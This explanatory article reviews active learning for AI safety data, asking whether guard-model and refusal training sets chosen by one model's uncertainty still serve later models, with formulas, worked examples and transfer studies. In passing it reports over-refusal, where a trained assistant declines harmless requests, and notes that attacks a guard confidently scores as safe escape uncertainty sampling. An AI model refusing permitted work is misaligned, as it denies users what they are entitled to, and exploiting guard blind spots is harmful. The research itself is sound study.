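# Do safety training sets chosen by one model's uncertainty stay useful for later models?

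## How a model's uncertainty selects safety training data

Active learning uses a model's own scores to choose which examples people label for a training set. Labelling text costs far more than collecting it, and much of the collected text would not improve the model because the model already handles it correctly. Uncertainty sampling, a form of active learning, therefore spends the labelling budget on the examples where the model's prediction is least confident. The method dates back at least to 1994, when David Lewis and William Gale used it to train text classifiers.

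Developers can collect safety data the same way. A labelled set tends to stay in use for years, but the model that picked the examples may be replaced by a newer one within months. So far, most direct tests of whether the examples still help the newer model have used ordinary text classification, so the answer for safety data rests partly on analogy.

### Two kinds of safety data

A guard model is a classifier that labels a user's prompt, or an assistant's response, as safe or unsafe. It is trained on labelled text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta made an early training set. The researchers took only the opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had released, and had a Llama model write a mix of compliant and refusing responses. Meta's red team, the staff who normally attack the company's models to find faults, then labelled the prompt and the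 response in each pair as safe or unsafe and gave each a category of harm. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters of which were used for training. Newer sets are far larger. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team reports more than 1.19 million samples, with a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or policy.

Refusal data train the assistant itself, pairing each prompt with a response that teaches the model when and how to decline, and when to comply. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits a typical refusal into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Training on such refusals can cause over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests. After Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on responses with both parts, the model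 declined to explain how to blow up a balloon as well as how to blow up a house.

A person can label a prompt as unsafe without considering which model will be trained on the label. A refusal also has wording, chosen by the particular person or model that wrote it, and an assistant trained on it learns that wording along with the decision to refuse. So both the choice of prompts and the wording of the responses in a refusal set may stop suiting a later model.

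### One round of active learning

Suppose a company runs a guard model, holds a million logged prompts that nobody has labelled, and can pay for 5,000 labels. The procedure, which Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, lay out in more detail, runs like this:

1. The company sets aside the million prompts as the pool, and trains a first guard model on a small labelled "seed" set.
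2. That model gives every prompt in the pool a probability of being harmful, and a formula turns the probability into an uncertainty score.
3. A script ranks the pool by score and selects the top 1,000 prompts.
4. People read those prompts and label them under the company's policy.
5. The company adds the new labels to the training set, retrains the model, and goes back to step 2 with fresh scores.

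The loop stops when the money runs out or the model does well enough on a test set.

Guard models built on language models make step 2 easy because they answer in words and assign each word a probability. Llama Guard's first output is either "safe" or "unsafe", and Inan and colleagues take the harm score directly from the probability of that first token. IBM's guard model answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a risk is present. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a refinement that adds up the probabilities of all spelling variants of each answer among the most likely tokens.

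Two formulas for the uncertainty score are common. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible labels:

$$H(x) = -\sum_i P(y_i \mid x)\,\log_2 P(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_i$ runs over the labels. High entropy means high uncertainty. The margin is the gap between the likeliest label $\hat{y}_1$ and the runner-up $\hat{y}_2$, so a small margin means high uncertainty:

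$$M(x) = P(\hat{y}_1 \mid x) - P(\hat{y}_2 \mid x)$$

Three invented prompts, with invented harm probabilities, come out as follows.

| Prompt | Harm probability | Entropy (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long should bread dough rise? | 0.03 | 0.194 | 0.94 |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | 0.48 | 0.999 | 0.04 |
| How do I read my ex's messages without her knowing? | 0.90 | 0.469 | 0.80 |

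If a person can label only one prompt, both formulas select the cleaning question. With two possible labels the formulas always agree, because each favours the prompt whose probability is nearest to 0.5, the model's decision boundary, where it switches from one answer to the other. With three they can disagree. Suppose a guard model uses the labels safe, controversial and unsafe. A prompt with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 has a margin of zero and an entropy of 1.12 bits. A prompt with probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 has a margin of 0.15 and an entropy of 1.54 bits. Margin sampling selects the first prompt and entropy sampling selects the second, so even one model can produce two different training sets from the same pool.

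Uncertainty sampling misses attacks that the guard misclassifies as harmless with high confidence. If someone phrases an attack so that the guard scores it at 0.03, it ranks with the harmless requests and labellers never see it.

The scores also depend on quirks of the model. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the prompt was a single space and 18.2% when it was only the word "unsafe", although neither prompt contains anything to judge. A score near 0.5 therefore describes how one model reacts to a text and is only a rough guide to how hard the text is to classify.

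The same calculation applies to refusal data. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, treat a model's refusal behaviour as a probability between 0 and 1. A developer could estimate it by sampling 50 replies to a prompt and counting the refusals. If there are 24, the estimate is 0.48, and the prompt goes to the top of the list because uncertainty is highest at 0.5. The method in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) instead picks prompts that lie near the boundary between refusing and answering in the model's internal representations. López-Ávila and colleagues write pairs of prompts on one topic that differ only in intent, one to refuse and one to answer. With any of these methods, a person or a model still has to write the responses.

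### What the method saves, and its relatives

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) uses a toy case to show how choosing which points to label can reduce the number of labels needed. Points lie on a line, with every point below an unknown cut-off in one class and every point above it in the other. If the points to label are chosen at random, the number needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error rate. An active learner can instead run a binary search, repeatedly labeling the middle point and discarding the half that cannot contain the cut-off. This takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, or about seven for a 1% error rate. The remaining labels can be inferred, provided there is only one cut-off.

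The gains are smaller on real text but can still be solid. On 2,000 Usenet posts about either baseball or hockey, Settles's classifier reached 81% accuracy after training on 30 labeled posts chosen by uncertainty, compared with 73% for 30 chosen at random. Logistic regression both chose the posts and learned from them. Published results usually use the same kind of model for both, but this may no longer hold when a company replaces its model.

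In step 3, uncertainty sampling may also pick near-duplicates, such as 200 rewordings of the cleaning question among the 1,000 most uncertain prompts. Selection by diversity picks examples that differ from one another, or from those already labelled, so that the batch covers more of the pool. In selection by committee, developers train several models on the current labels and pick the examples on which the models' predictions disagree most. Developers can combine methods, as Google did with uncertainty and diversity for its ShieldGemma guard models. Disagreement can also supply the label. The Qwen team trained models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and labelled texts "controversial" when the models' verdicts conflicted. Margatina and Aletras found no selection method in the literature that consistently beats the rest.

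The method has not become routine either. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey with 144 respondents, found that large language models have become the usual model in the loop, but barriers from more than a decade earlier persist. Set-up is still complicated, savings are hard to guarantee, and annotation tools need improvement.

### When another model inherits the set

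The terms "acquisition model" and "successor model" come from *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018). The acquisition model's scores determine which examples people label. A successor model is a different model, usually a later one, that trains on the resulting set. Lowell and colleagues pointed out that hand-labelled data tend to outlast models because labelling is expensive. They then tested on several text classifiers how well data selected using one model worked for training another.

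Safety datasets stay in use for years. The guard models in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) were trained on datasets published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Kim and Kim took 256 examples from a 2024 collection called Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, edited the responses, and used them on four base models, only one of which was a Llama. This reuse does not show whether a set selected by one model would serve the next model as well as a random set would.

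Settles warned in 2009 that a training set built with an active learner is "inherently tied to the learning model that was used ...". The labelled examples are no longer a random draw from the underlying data, he wrote, and they may be less useful if the developer switches to another class of model. This was a caveat in a chapter that was favourable to active learning overall. Margatina and Aletras quoted the warning fourteen years later under the heading "The Test of Time", and added that researchers still rarely check whether data selected with one model benefit a second.

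The term "model class" has also become less clear. Settles's examples included logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines, which learn in different ways. A company that replaces its guard today will probably swap one transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, for another. The new model may differ in architecture, pretraining text, size, or all three. The guards in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) started from different transformer architectures and were all trained on one labelled set, AEGIS 2.0. Qwen3Guard comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It is unclear which of these changes would have counted as a new model class in 2009, and a result about one kind of change may not hold for another.

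### Useful compared with what?

Whether an old training set "stays useful" depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a developer inherits 5,000 labelled prompts that an old guard model selected. In this invented example, which assumes an equal rate of false alarms throughout, the new guard catches 70% of the harmful prompts in a test without further training and 85% after training on the inherited set. It would have caught 82% after training on 5,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool, and 88% after training on 5,000 it selected itself. The inherited set is therefore much better than nothing and better than the random set, but worse than the new guard's own selection. If the inherited set had raised the rate to only 79%, labelling random prompts would have been the better choice in the first place, but the inherited set would still be worth using because it improves on 70%.

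The main test below compares the selected set with a random set of equal size, the random baseline. Developers face this choice when they first pay for labels, because they can always label a random set and the successor model usually does not exist yet. The successor's own selection matters later, when developers decide whether to pay for labels again. Beating no added data is an easy test for a guard model's training set. It is harder for refusal data, because extra refusal examples can make an assistant worse by teaching it to refuse harmless requests.

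However, a successor model that does worse on an inherited set than on a randomly chosen one may have inherited a set that was poor from the start. Settles cited work in which active selection sometimes needed more labels than random selection even though the model class never changed, and other work in which general selection strategies often did much worse than random when used to pick examples in batches. To attribute the poor result to the change of model, an experimenter has to show that the selection helped the acquisition model.

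Training sets of equal size may also take different amounts of time to label. Margatina and Aletras note that examples that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too, while simulations treat every label as equally quick to produce. Five thousand borderline prompts could easily take longer to label than five thousand random ones, most of which may be as simple as the question about bread.

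## Why a selected set can lose value when the model changes

A random sample resembles the pool it came from and isn't tailored to any one model, whereas a selected sample reflects what the acquisition model was uncertain about. In an invented example, a pool of 10,000 prompts contains 100 harmful ones, and 200 prompts can be labelled. A random sample of 200 would contain about two harmful prompts, while the 200 that the current guard model is least certain about contain 60.

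Sixty harmful examples are clearly more useful than two, probably for any guard. But 30% of the selected set is harmful, compared with 1% of the pool. The set also leaves out 30 harmful prompts of an unfamiliar kind, which the guard scores as safe with high confidence, and ten so blatant that the guard already scores them as harmful with high confidence. This mismatch between the labelled set and the pool is selection bias, and most of the theory concerns whether a developer can correct it.

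### Weighting by the selection probability

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is on an example. The developer wants a low average loss over the whole pool:

$$R(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(h)$$

Here $h$ is the model, $N$ is the number of prompts in the pool, and $\ell_i(h)$ is the model's loss on prompt $i$. The developer can't compute $\ell_i$ without a label, and a plain average over the labelled prompts overweights the kinds of prompt that the acquisition model picks.

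Now suppose each prompt had a known selection probability $p_i$. Let $Q_i$ be 1 if the developer labelled prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, and count each labelled prompt $1/p_i$ times:

$$\hat R(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{Q_i}{p_i}\,\ell_i(h)$$

Over many repetitions of the selection, $Q_i$ averages $p_i$, which cancels the $p_i$ underneath:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R(h)]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{p_i}\,\ell_i(h)=R(h)$$

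A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of being selected is given a weight of four, so that it also represents three similar prompts that were not selected. The derivation holds for any model $h$, whichever model set the probabilities. The weighted loss is therefore also correct on average for a later model, provided that the probabilities were recorded.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) turned this into an algorithm. Examples arrive one at a time. For each, the algorithm sets $p$ to the largest gap in loss between any two candidate models that still do well on the labels so far, then obtains the label with probability $p$. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, a linear classifier trained this way matched one trained on every label, while using less than a third of them. On a spam dataset, decision trees reached 9.0% error with 44% of the labels,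 against 8.9% with all of them. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) uses the same weights.

A fixed pool needs a slightly different formula, because the chances change after each pick. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived one. If the developer makes $M$ picks in all, and the $m$-th pick had probability $q_m$ among the prompts then left, its weight is

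$$v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

Under random choice $q_m$ is $1/(N-m+1)$, the bracket is zero and every weight is 1, as it should be.

### Prompts that had no chance

Ordinary uncertainty sampling defeats all of this. A script that ranks the pool and takes the top 200 gives those prompts a selection probability of 1 and every other prompt a probability of 0. The weights all come out as 1 and correct nothing. No weight can bring back the other 9,800 prompts, since there is no labelled example to attach it to. Farquhar and colleagues worked out what goes missing: if $I$ is the set of prompts with no chance of selection, the weighted loss falls short of the true one, on average, by

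$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in I}\ell_i(h)$$

In the invented pool, $I$ includes the 30 unfamiliar attacks. A new guard could misjudge all 30 and its training loss would not change.

Further rounds of selection may not help either. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, call the general pattern the "missed cluster problem" and credit it to Dasgupta and Hsu. If the first labels come from two groups in the middle of the data, a learner that samples near its decision boundary keeps choosing points between those groups and never samples the outlying group that would have given it a better boundary.

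The standard remedy is to leave some of the selection to chance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either turning the scores into selection probabilities or picking at random a fixed fraction of the time. Suppose the company takes the 180 most uncertain prompts and draws the other 20 at random from the remaining 9,820. Each leftover prompt has a 20 in 9,820 chance of being selected, or about 0.2%, so the formula applies again. The expected number of unfamiliar attacks among the 20 is 30 × 0.2%, or about 0.06, and each one found would have a weight of 491.

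This is exactly right on average, because 0.06 × 491 is 30. But the company makes the selection only once. About 94 times in 100, it finds none of the 30, and the weighted loss leaves out that kind of attack. In the other six, it nearly always finds just one, which then counts as 491 prompts when there are only 30. The 20 random prompts, which are usually all harmless, also carry 98% of the total weight, while the 180 prompts the company deliberately selected carry under 2%.

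The random baseline is not much better at finding these attacks. Two hundred random labels would include 0.6 of the 30 on average, and more than half the time they would include none. A group this rare is hard to find with 200 labels unless the developer has some other clue about it.

Beygelzimer and colleagues proved a guarantee that shows how the cost grows. If no selection probability falls below $p_{\min}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the weighted loss of every model in a finite class $H$ is within

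$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

of its true loss after $T$ examples. Nothing requires $H$ to be the acquisition model's own class, so this covers a successor as well. But the error grows as $1/p_{\min}$, and in the worst case the method needs $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary training. That is 200 times for a floor of 10%, and half a million times for the 0.2% in the example. Real results are far better than the worst case, as the spam figures show, but the guarantee itself is worth very little to a company with 200 labels.

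### Which models can share a set

Even with perfect weights, the labels are still concentrated where the acquisition model selected them. Van Tulder and Loog illustrate this with points on a line in four clusters, whose labels alternate between plus and minus. The two middle clusters are large, and the two outer ones hold 1% of the points each. A linear classifier can split the line only once, and the best split is between the large clusters, so active learning concentrates its labels there. A more flexible successor could also classify the outer clusters correctly, but it has hardly any examples of them. With small training sets, it did worse when trained on the selected points than on random ones, even with the weights.

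They also tested four real or simulated datasets, using a linear model to select the data and six other classifiers as successors, with mixed results. On Arabic handwriting, one successor did better with the weighted selection than with random data and another did about equally well with either, while plain uncertainty sampling was much worse than random for both. On a simulated lung cancer dataset, the weighted selection was sometimes the worst choice, and dropping the weights improved it.

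From this they argue that no selected set can be at least as good as a random one for every possible successor. Active learning saves labels by neglecting some regions, and for any region there is some classifier that depends on labels from it. Reuse can be guaranteed on every problem only if the successor can't represent any boundary that the acquisition model couldn't, and the acquisition model's best solution is available to the successor. Replacing a guard with a more capable one will usually break the first condition, since extra flexibility is much of the reason to upgrade. The guarantee is then lost, but the set may still transfer well on many problems.

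A selected set is more likely to stay useful if the developer knows all the models in advance. In *Active Learning for Multiple Target Models*, Huang, Li and Tang (2025) considered one labelled set that has to serve several models. Suppose three models need 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 random labels. A random set of 3,000 serves all three. If active learning halves each figure, separate selections for the three models take 500, 1,000 and 1,500 labels. Unless those selections overlap, they total 3,000 labels, so active learning saves nothing over the random set.

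They get around this by running one active learner over all the model families together until its error is at most $\varepsilon/2$. The developer then picks the model in each family that agrees most often with the learned classifier. Each chosen model's error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in its family. In the 2022 conference version, Tang and Huang show that the number of labels can then grow with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whereas random labelling may need a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that at least one family contains a perfect classifier. It also requires a list of the families, which can't include guards that haven't been designed yet.

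Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, studied a case closer to reusing a selected set for a later model, in which one model (the "surrogate") scores the examples and another trains on them. In a test on about 34,000 images, a surrogate trained on 1,472 examples selected about as well as one trained on 14,720. So a selection can be useful even when it comes from a much weaker model. However, the two surrogates differed in how much data they had seen, which is a milder change than a new architecture.

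They also found that weighting by $1/p$ can be arbitrarily worse than leaving the selection biased. Hard examples make the loss rise more steeply around the best solution, so fewer of them are needed to locate it, and the weights cancel this advantage. However, selecting only the hardest examples can still fail badly.

### Neural networks may not need the correction

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether removing the bias produces better models. It did for linear regression, where a few weighted points gave nearly the same line as the whole pool would have. For a neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained on handwritten digits, the weights removed the bias but the network got slightly worse.

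Their explanation is that two errors cancel in a flexible network. The network overfits, so its loss is lower on the training examples than on new ones, but active learning picks unusually hard examples, which raises the training loss. A simple model hardly overfits, so there is little to offset the bias from selecting hard examples, and that bias only does harm.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation with a type of network that overfits less. If it were right, correcting the bias should have helped, but the correction made little or no difference across nine regression datasets. They suggest that the weights used in the correction add random variation, which cancels any benefit. The two groups disagree about the reason, but neither found that weighting improves a neural network.

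Weights may do so little in large models for a simpler reason. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a deep network early in training, but that this effect fades as long as the network can separate the training examples by class. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of this. A guard with billions of parameters can easily fit 200 prompts, or 5,000, so a weight of 491 might have little effect on it unless training stops early. Byrd and Lipton also found that some forms of regularisation, which limit how freely a network fits its data, restore part of the weights' effect.

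These results don't settle what happens to a later model, because in the neural-network tests by both Farquhar's and Murray's groups, the network that chose the examples also trained on them. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, regard the effect of the bias on a later model as an open question. If the errors do cancel, there is some cause for worry, because the cancellation depends on the examples being hard for the model being trained. Prompts that were hard for the earlier model may be easy for the later one, which would then train on a skewed sample without the cancellation.

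The advice from Farquhar and colleagues doesn't give a clear answer for safety data, either. They expect the correction to matter more when one class is rare and less when the training data don't represent what the model will face later. Safety data meet both conditions, because harmful prompts are rare and attackers constantly change their methods.

### What carries over to the next model

The 200 selected prompts in the example bring two different benefits, and a change of model affects them differently.

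The selected set contains 60 harmful prompts, where a random set would have had two. A request for help with poisoning someone is harmful whichever guard model classifies it, so these labels should be useful to almost any successor. OpenAI has measured this kind of increase in harmful examples in its own moderation data. Harmful prompts are much rarer in real traffic than in the selected set, so a successor trained on it may raise too many false alarms unless developers adjust for the difference.

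The other benefit comes from the 200 prompts lying along the old guard's decision boundary. Many of the 140 harmless ones will resemble "how do I kill a Python process?", which the old guard nearly flagged because of one word. If the new guard already handles that word well, training on the label adds almost nothing, and the new guard may be uncertain about entirely different prompts. How much is lost depends on how similar the two boundaries are. Jelenić and colleagues speculate that different models learn roughly the same boundary overall but are most uncertain about different parts of it. In that case, a small selection would mostly help the model that chose it, and a larger one would transfer better because it covers more of the boundary.

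The selected set's value to a later model therefore depends heavily on how rare harmful examples are in the pool. If they make up 1% of the pool, the selected set could be more useful to a later model than a random set, even if all 140 harmless prompts contributed nothing. If they make up half, a random set also contains plenty of them, and selection adds little beyond a better boundary for the model that did the selecting. Many standard text-classification datasets have fairly balanced classes, so experiments on them mostly measure this boundary improvement, which is less likely to carry over to a later model.

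The prompts in a refusal set divide the same way. The theory doesn't cover the written responses, because it treats each label as a fixed fact about the prompt.

Some uncertain prompts don't help any model. If the policy is unclear about a request and careful labellers split evenly on it, the correct score is 0.5, and another label would be effectively random. Entropy and margin can't distinguish such a prompt from one the guard hasn't learned yet. *Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions* (Khosla et al., 2022) tested active learners on a mixture of data sources, some with noisier labels than others. The learners drew heavily on the noisiest source, even when it consisted of plain coloured images with random labels, and failed badly as a result.

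Margatina and Aletras describe a similar failure in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing clusters of outliers and did poorly, but it beat random selection once researchers removed those examples from the pool. A safety team would have to be more careful about removing them, because the prompts that labellers can't agree on include some for which the policy has yet to be decided, and the guard will still have to classify those when users send them.

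## Experiments with unlike text classifiers

No selected set can suit every possible later model, but transfer experiments measure how often reuse fails in practice. Researchers take a dataset that people have already labelled, hide the labels and let one model select examples. They then reveal the labels of those examples, train a different model on them and compare the result with the random baseline.

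### Early results on parsing and entity tagging

In *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning*, Tomanek and Morik (2011) trace the idea to 1994, when David Lewis and Jason Catlett used logistic regression to select training texts for a decision tree and reported good results.

Ten years later, Baldridge and Osborne (2004) found in *Active Learning and the Total Cost of Annotation* that when a different model reuses the data, the gains "may be negligible or even negative". Their task was parse selection. An English sentence can have dozens of possible grammatical analyses, and the annotator finds the right one by marking properties as true or false. Baldridge and Osborne measured labelling effort by counting these decisions.

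One model needed 4,780 decisions to reach 73% accuracy when it selected its own sentences. It needed 6,840 when a closely related model selected them, 8,260 when a weak and dissimilar model did, and 8,560 when they were chosen at random. To reach only 65%, it needed 1,160 decisions with random sentences, 1,660 with the related model's selections and 2,650 with the weak model's. Across nine pairings of different models, reused selections required fewer decisions than random ones in one pairing at 65% accuracy, in five at 70% and in eight at 73%. They always required more decisions than the later model's own selections.

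Part of the early loss comes from counting labeling decisions instead of sentences. Uncertain sentences tend to be more ambiguous, so each one takes more decisions to label. When every sentence counts the same, which is closer to comparing sets of equal size, the reused selections usually beat random ones.

One pairing resembles a company that upgrades from a weak model to its best one. The weak model used only a small share of the available features, and the strong model combined three other models. To reach 73%, the strong model needed 3,700 decisions on sentences the weak model selected, about the same as the 3,680 it needed on random sentences. It would have needed 2,050 on sentences it selected itself.

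Baldridge and Osborne thought that reuse worked best between related models, meaning models that rank the possible analyses of a sentence in a similar order. Tomanek and Morik tested a version of this idea on five general datasets with four learning algorithms. They also ran reuse experiments with five algorithms on two collections of text, where the task was entity tagging, which means marking the names of things such as people or genes. They scored each pairing as

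$$\mathrm{REU}=\frac{A_{\text{other}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{own}}-A_{\text{random}}}-1$$

Here $A$ is the area under the successor's learning curve, in effect its average accuracy over a stretch of training. The successor trains on another model's selection, on random data or on its own selection. A score of 0 means the other model's selection was as good as the successor's own, and −1 means the other model's selection was no better than random data. If average accuracy were 83% with the other model's selection, 80% with random data and 84% with the successor's own selection, the score would be −0.25.

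Reuse beat random data in 45 of the 60 pairings on the general datasets and in 36 of the 40 in entity tagging. Eight of the 15 failures on the general datasets came from a single dataset, and all four in entity tagging came from one collection with naive Bayes as the successor. In 14 of the 100 pairings, the successor did at least as well with another model's selection as with its own.

Similarity between models did not predict how well one model's selections worked for another. Tomanek and Morik measured how closely two models agreed about which examples were most uncertain, and on the general datasets the correlation between this agreement and the reuse score ranged from slightly positive to clearly negative. Reuse also depends on which model selects the examples, which a symmetric measure of similarity can't capture. On one dataset, naive Bayes selected better examples for a decision tree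 than the tree's own method did (0.48), but the tree's selections were much worse than random for naive Bayes (−2.13). A developer therefore can't assume that an old set will stay useful just because the new model behaves much like the old one.

### Three classifiers in every pairing

Lowell and colleagues extended the question to neural networks in experiments with three text classifiers that work quite differently. A support vector machine (SVM) assigns weights to the words in a text and ignores their order. A convolutional network (CNN) detects informative short phrases. An LSTM processes the words in sequence, here in both directions. They used each classifier to select data for itself and for the other two.

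The experiments used four datasets: sentences from movie reviews (positive or negative), statements (subjective or objective), questions from the TREC collection (six topics) and customer reviews of products (positive or negative). The researchers kept a fifth of each dataset for testing and used the rest as the pool. They compared the models after 10% and 20% of the pool had been selected. For customer reviews, 20% is about 600 reviews, and for movie reviews it is about 1,700 sentences. Every figure is an average of ten runs.

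The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for entropy-based uncertainty sampling at 20% of the pool.

| Dataset | Successor | Random set | SVM's selection | CNN's selection | LSTM's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | SVM | 68.2 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| | CNN | 69.4 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| | LSTM | 67.2 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| Subjectivity | SVM | 87.5 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| | CNN | 87.9 | 87.6 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
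| | LSTM | 86.7 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| TREC questions | SVM | 74.1 | 74.7 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| | CNN | 76.1 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| | LSTM | 71.5 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| Customer reviews | SVM | 73.6 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 71.1 |
| | CNN | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.8 | 71.5 |
| | LSTM | 68.0 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 66.3 |

Lowell and colleagues also tried selection by a committee of ten models, and a rule called BALD, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off and selects the texts on which the runs disagree. Across all three rules and both sizes, the selected set beat the random baseline in 60.9% of cases when the model that selected the texts was also trained on them, but in only 37.5% when a different model was trained on them. With uncertainty sampling alone, the selected set beat the baseline in 17 of 24 cases with the same model and 20 of 48 with a different one.

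In 111 of the 128 transfers, the successor's accuracy was within two points of what it reached with random data. In the other 17, it was always lower, and 16 of those were on the two smallest datasets. The largest loss was on customer reviews, where a CNN reached 74.1% with random data but only 65.2% with data that a committee of LSTMs had selected.

That drop is weaker evidence against reuse than it looks, because the committee's selection was already poor before any other model used it. The LSTM also did worse with that selection, scoring 65.4% compared with 68.0% with random data. The LSTM's result on movie reviews is clearer evidence. The SVM's selection raised the SVM's own accuracy from 68.2% to 69.0% but lowered the LSTM's from 67.2% to 65.1%.

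The full results make it possible to separate poor selection from poor transfer. In 39 cases, the selected data beat random data for the model that selected it. Each of these selections was transferred to two other models, and 39 of the 78 transfers beat random data. Selections that had not helped their own model beat random data in only 9 of 50 transfers, which is a large part of why the overall success rate was only 37.5%. The 50% rate for the selections that had helped is about what would be expected if they were as good as random sets for the new models. On these datasets, changing the model tended to remove the benefit of selection without making the selected data much worse than random data.

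Transfers to the LSTM also failed more often than transfers to the other two models. With uncertainty sampling, the LSTM beat its random baseline in 2 of 16 transfers, while the SVM and the CNN together beat theirs in 18 of 32. Van Tulder and Loog's argument predicts some of this, since the SVM is too simple to represent the boundaries an LSTM can learn. It doesn't obviously explain why the LSTM didn't beat its baseline in any of the eight transfers from the CNN. The LSTM had the lowest accuracy of the three in every comparison when trained on randomly selected data, so it may simply have been the hardest to train on a few hundred examples.

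If Jelenić and colleagues' speculation is right, larger selections should transfer better, but these experiments give only weak evidence of that. Transferred selections beat random data in 22 of 64 cases when they made up 10% of the pool and in 26 of 64 when they made up 20%, and the whole increase came from the movie review and TREC datasets.

Small technical choices also mattered. Lowell and colleagues at first got results very different from those of an earlier study with a similar set-up. Much of the gap arose because the two studies used different standard collections of pretrained word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the start of training. If a change that small can alter whether active learning helps, a one-point gain or loss in a single pairing is weak evidence about the next pairing.

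Transfer again worked better for entity tagging. The researchers used two collections, one of news and one of mixed sources, with an older statistical tagger and a neural one. Of 16 transfers, 15 beat random data and one tied. Trained on 10% of the larger collection, the older tagger scored 73.8 with random sentences, 75.5 with its own selection and 75.4 with the neural tagger's. These are F1 scores, which account for both missed names and false ones.

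Lowell and colleagues don't explain why their results differ between tagging and classification. One possible reason is that most words in ordinary text aren't part of a name, so a selection with more names, or more unusual ones, should help any tagger. In the same way, extra harmful prompts should help almost any guard.

### Larger pools

All four classification datasets had fewer than 11,000 texts. In *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019) ran uncertainty sampling on eight much larger datasets, with 120,000 to 3.6 million texts each, and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used FastText, a small and fast neural classifier. Its final selections from different random seed sets shared between 43% and 80% of their examples, compared with less than 4% expected by chance, so the selection was fairly stable, at least for one kind of model.

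They also checked whether the selected set contained an SVM's support vectors, the examples that fix the position of its boundary. On four datasets, it contained between 45% and 86% of them. This is weaker evidence for transfer than it looks because the SVM used features that FastText had learned, so the two models already had much in common.

Prabhu and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from ULMFiT, a far larger network than FastText. They trained it on sets that FastText had selected, which were 5 to 40 times smaller than the full data, and it reached state-of-the-art accuracy. This shows that a small selected set can replace a huge one, but not that it beats a random set of the same size. When a pool has millions of texts, a random fortieth of it may also be a very good training set.

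### Is the problem active learning or the selection rule?

Lowell and colleagues tested only three rules, and a better one might transfer well. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Behaviors of Optimal Deep Active Learning Algorithms*, looked for the best result any rule could achieve. Their program started with a random order for labelling the pool, then repeatedly swapped or replaced examples, retrained the model and checked it on a large labelled set. It kept the changes that helped, and some that didn't, to avoid getting stuck. After 30,000 steps it had an order close to the best one. No developer could select data this way, because the search needs all the labels in advance.

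The transfer test used requests to a digital assistant about alarms, with seven possible intents, such as creating or silencing an alarm. Each order contained 160 requests from a pool of 800. For an LSTM, the average score during training was 0.816 with a random order, 0.858 with the best standard rule and 0.887 with the searched order. The researchers then used orders chosen with one model to train another, across an LSTM, a CNN, a network that averages word vectors, and RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. The searched order beat a random one in every pairing and at least matched the best standard rule in all but one, from RoBERTa to the averaging network.

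So data that are excellent for one model can also be good for a very different one. The standard rules also lost less in transfer here than in the experiments by Lowell and colleagues.

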